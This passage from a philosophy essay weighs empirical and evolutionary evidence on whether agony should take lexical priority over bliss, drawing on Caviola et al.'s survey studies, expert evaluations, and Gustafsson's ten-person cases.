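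The extra weight on suffering may partly come from the question the researchers asked. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* summarises two expert evaluations of the work of Caviola and colleagues, commissioned by The Unjournal. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, points out that the researchers asked how many happy people would make a world good overall, but not how many unhappy people would make it bad. Suppose people call a world good only if at least 60 percent of its inhabitants are happy, and bad only if at least 60 percent are unhappy. They treat happiness and suffering alike, but their answer to the first question alone would make them seem to give suffering more weight.

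Other results cast doubt on how well people reason about populations. Participants cared about average happiness as well as the total, and even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. By that reasoning, adding an eleventh person who was almost as miserable would improve a world of ten people in extreme misery. Participants preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

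The other expert, who was anonymous, noted that in one experiment fewer than half of participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. Only 35 percent calculated the totals correctly when the people were happy, and 26 percent when they were unhappy. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by the economist Spears, in which only 46 percent of people thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one. Some of the others may have held the respectable view that extra happy people don't make a world better. But someone who is indifferent between ten billion excellent lives and many more isn't well placed to judge whether some still larger number would outweigh torture.

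All this weakens the intuition against the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because that intuition depends on people appreciating the value of trillions of barely good lives. It weakens the reaction to Tsai's case too, because two trillion lives of near-agony are just as hard to imagine. If anything, people who ignore numbers will find Tsai's trade less terrible than they should.

### Evolution on both sides

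Tomasik takes from Carl Shulman the evolutionary explanation that an animal can lose far more from a single event than it can gain. This explanation also casts doubt on the intuition that agony outranks joy. The feeling that no joy could make up for being eaten alive may exist because it kept our ancestors alive, whether or not it is true.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called negativity bias, in milder cases. Losing money affects people more than gaining it, and bad social interactions affect them more than good ones. In an experiment that Caviola and colleagues cite, people judged someone who had done two very bad things to be immoral, even though that person had done many more very good things. Someone could suspect that lexical priority for agony is an extreme form of the same bias. But the evidence is mixed, since a study by Tappin and Capraro found that the preference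 for doing good was as strong as the preference for avoiding harm.

Bergman replies that evolution can give people true beliefs by accident, but this reply relies on reflection to sort the true beliefs from the false. For instance, people naturally care more about relatives than about strangers, but on reflection many conclude that a distant stranger's life matters just as much. This example is awkward for Bergman because reflection overturns the natural feeling.

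Evolution also helps explain intuitions on the other side. Natural selection favours creatures that want to stay alive and have descendants, so people would probably be horrified by an empty world even if it were better than a populated one. Knutsson cites David Benatar's argument that biases also make most people overrate the quality of their own lives. Someone who dismisses people's horror at agony because evolution explains it should be equally suspicious of their horror at extinction.

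Evolution also does not favour infinite weights over large finite ones. No animal ever had to choose between agony and a trillion years of bliss, so a creature that would refuse any amount of bliss would have behaved the same way as one that would accept agony only in return for at least a trillion years of bliss. If evolution shaped how strongly people reject such trades, there was no selection pressure for their reactions to be right about whether some larger amount of bliss would be enough.

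Some intuitions about these cases withstand scrutiny better than others because they don't depend on large numbers. Gustafsson's C and D involve only ten people. In C, all ten have a century of bliss, and one of them briefly suffers the mildest pain above the threshold. In D, all ten suffer for a century just below it. A preference for C can't be explained by trouble imagining large numbers. The outweighing view can face a similarly small case, in which one person has fifty years of torture and fifty years of equally intense bliss. Its supporters can reject that life by giving torture more weight, but then any period of bliss they think would make up for the torture may be too long to imagine.

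A defender of lexical priority can question whether people imagine D correctly. Pain just below the threshold would normally become unbearable long before a century had passed, so people may be picturing agony. In Gustafsson's case, the pain stays bearable to the end. D might seem less terrible if people imagined it that way, but the defense works only if D also seems better than a century of bliss with one brief moment of slightly worse pain.
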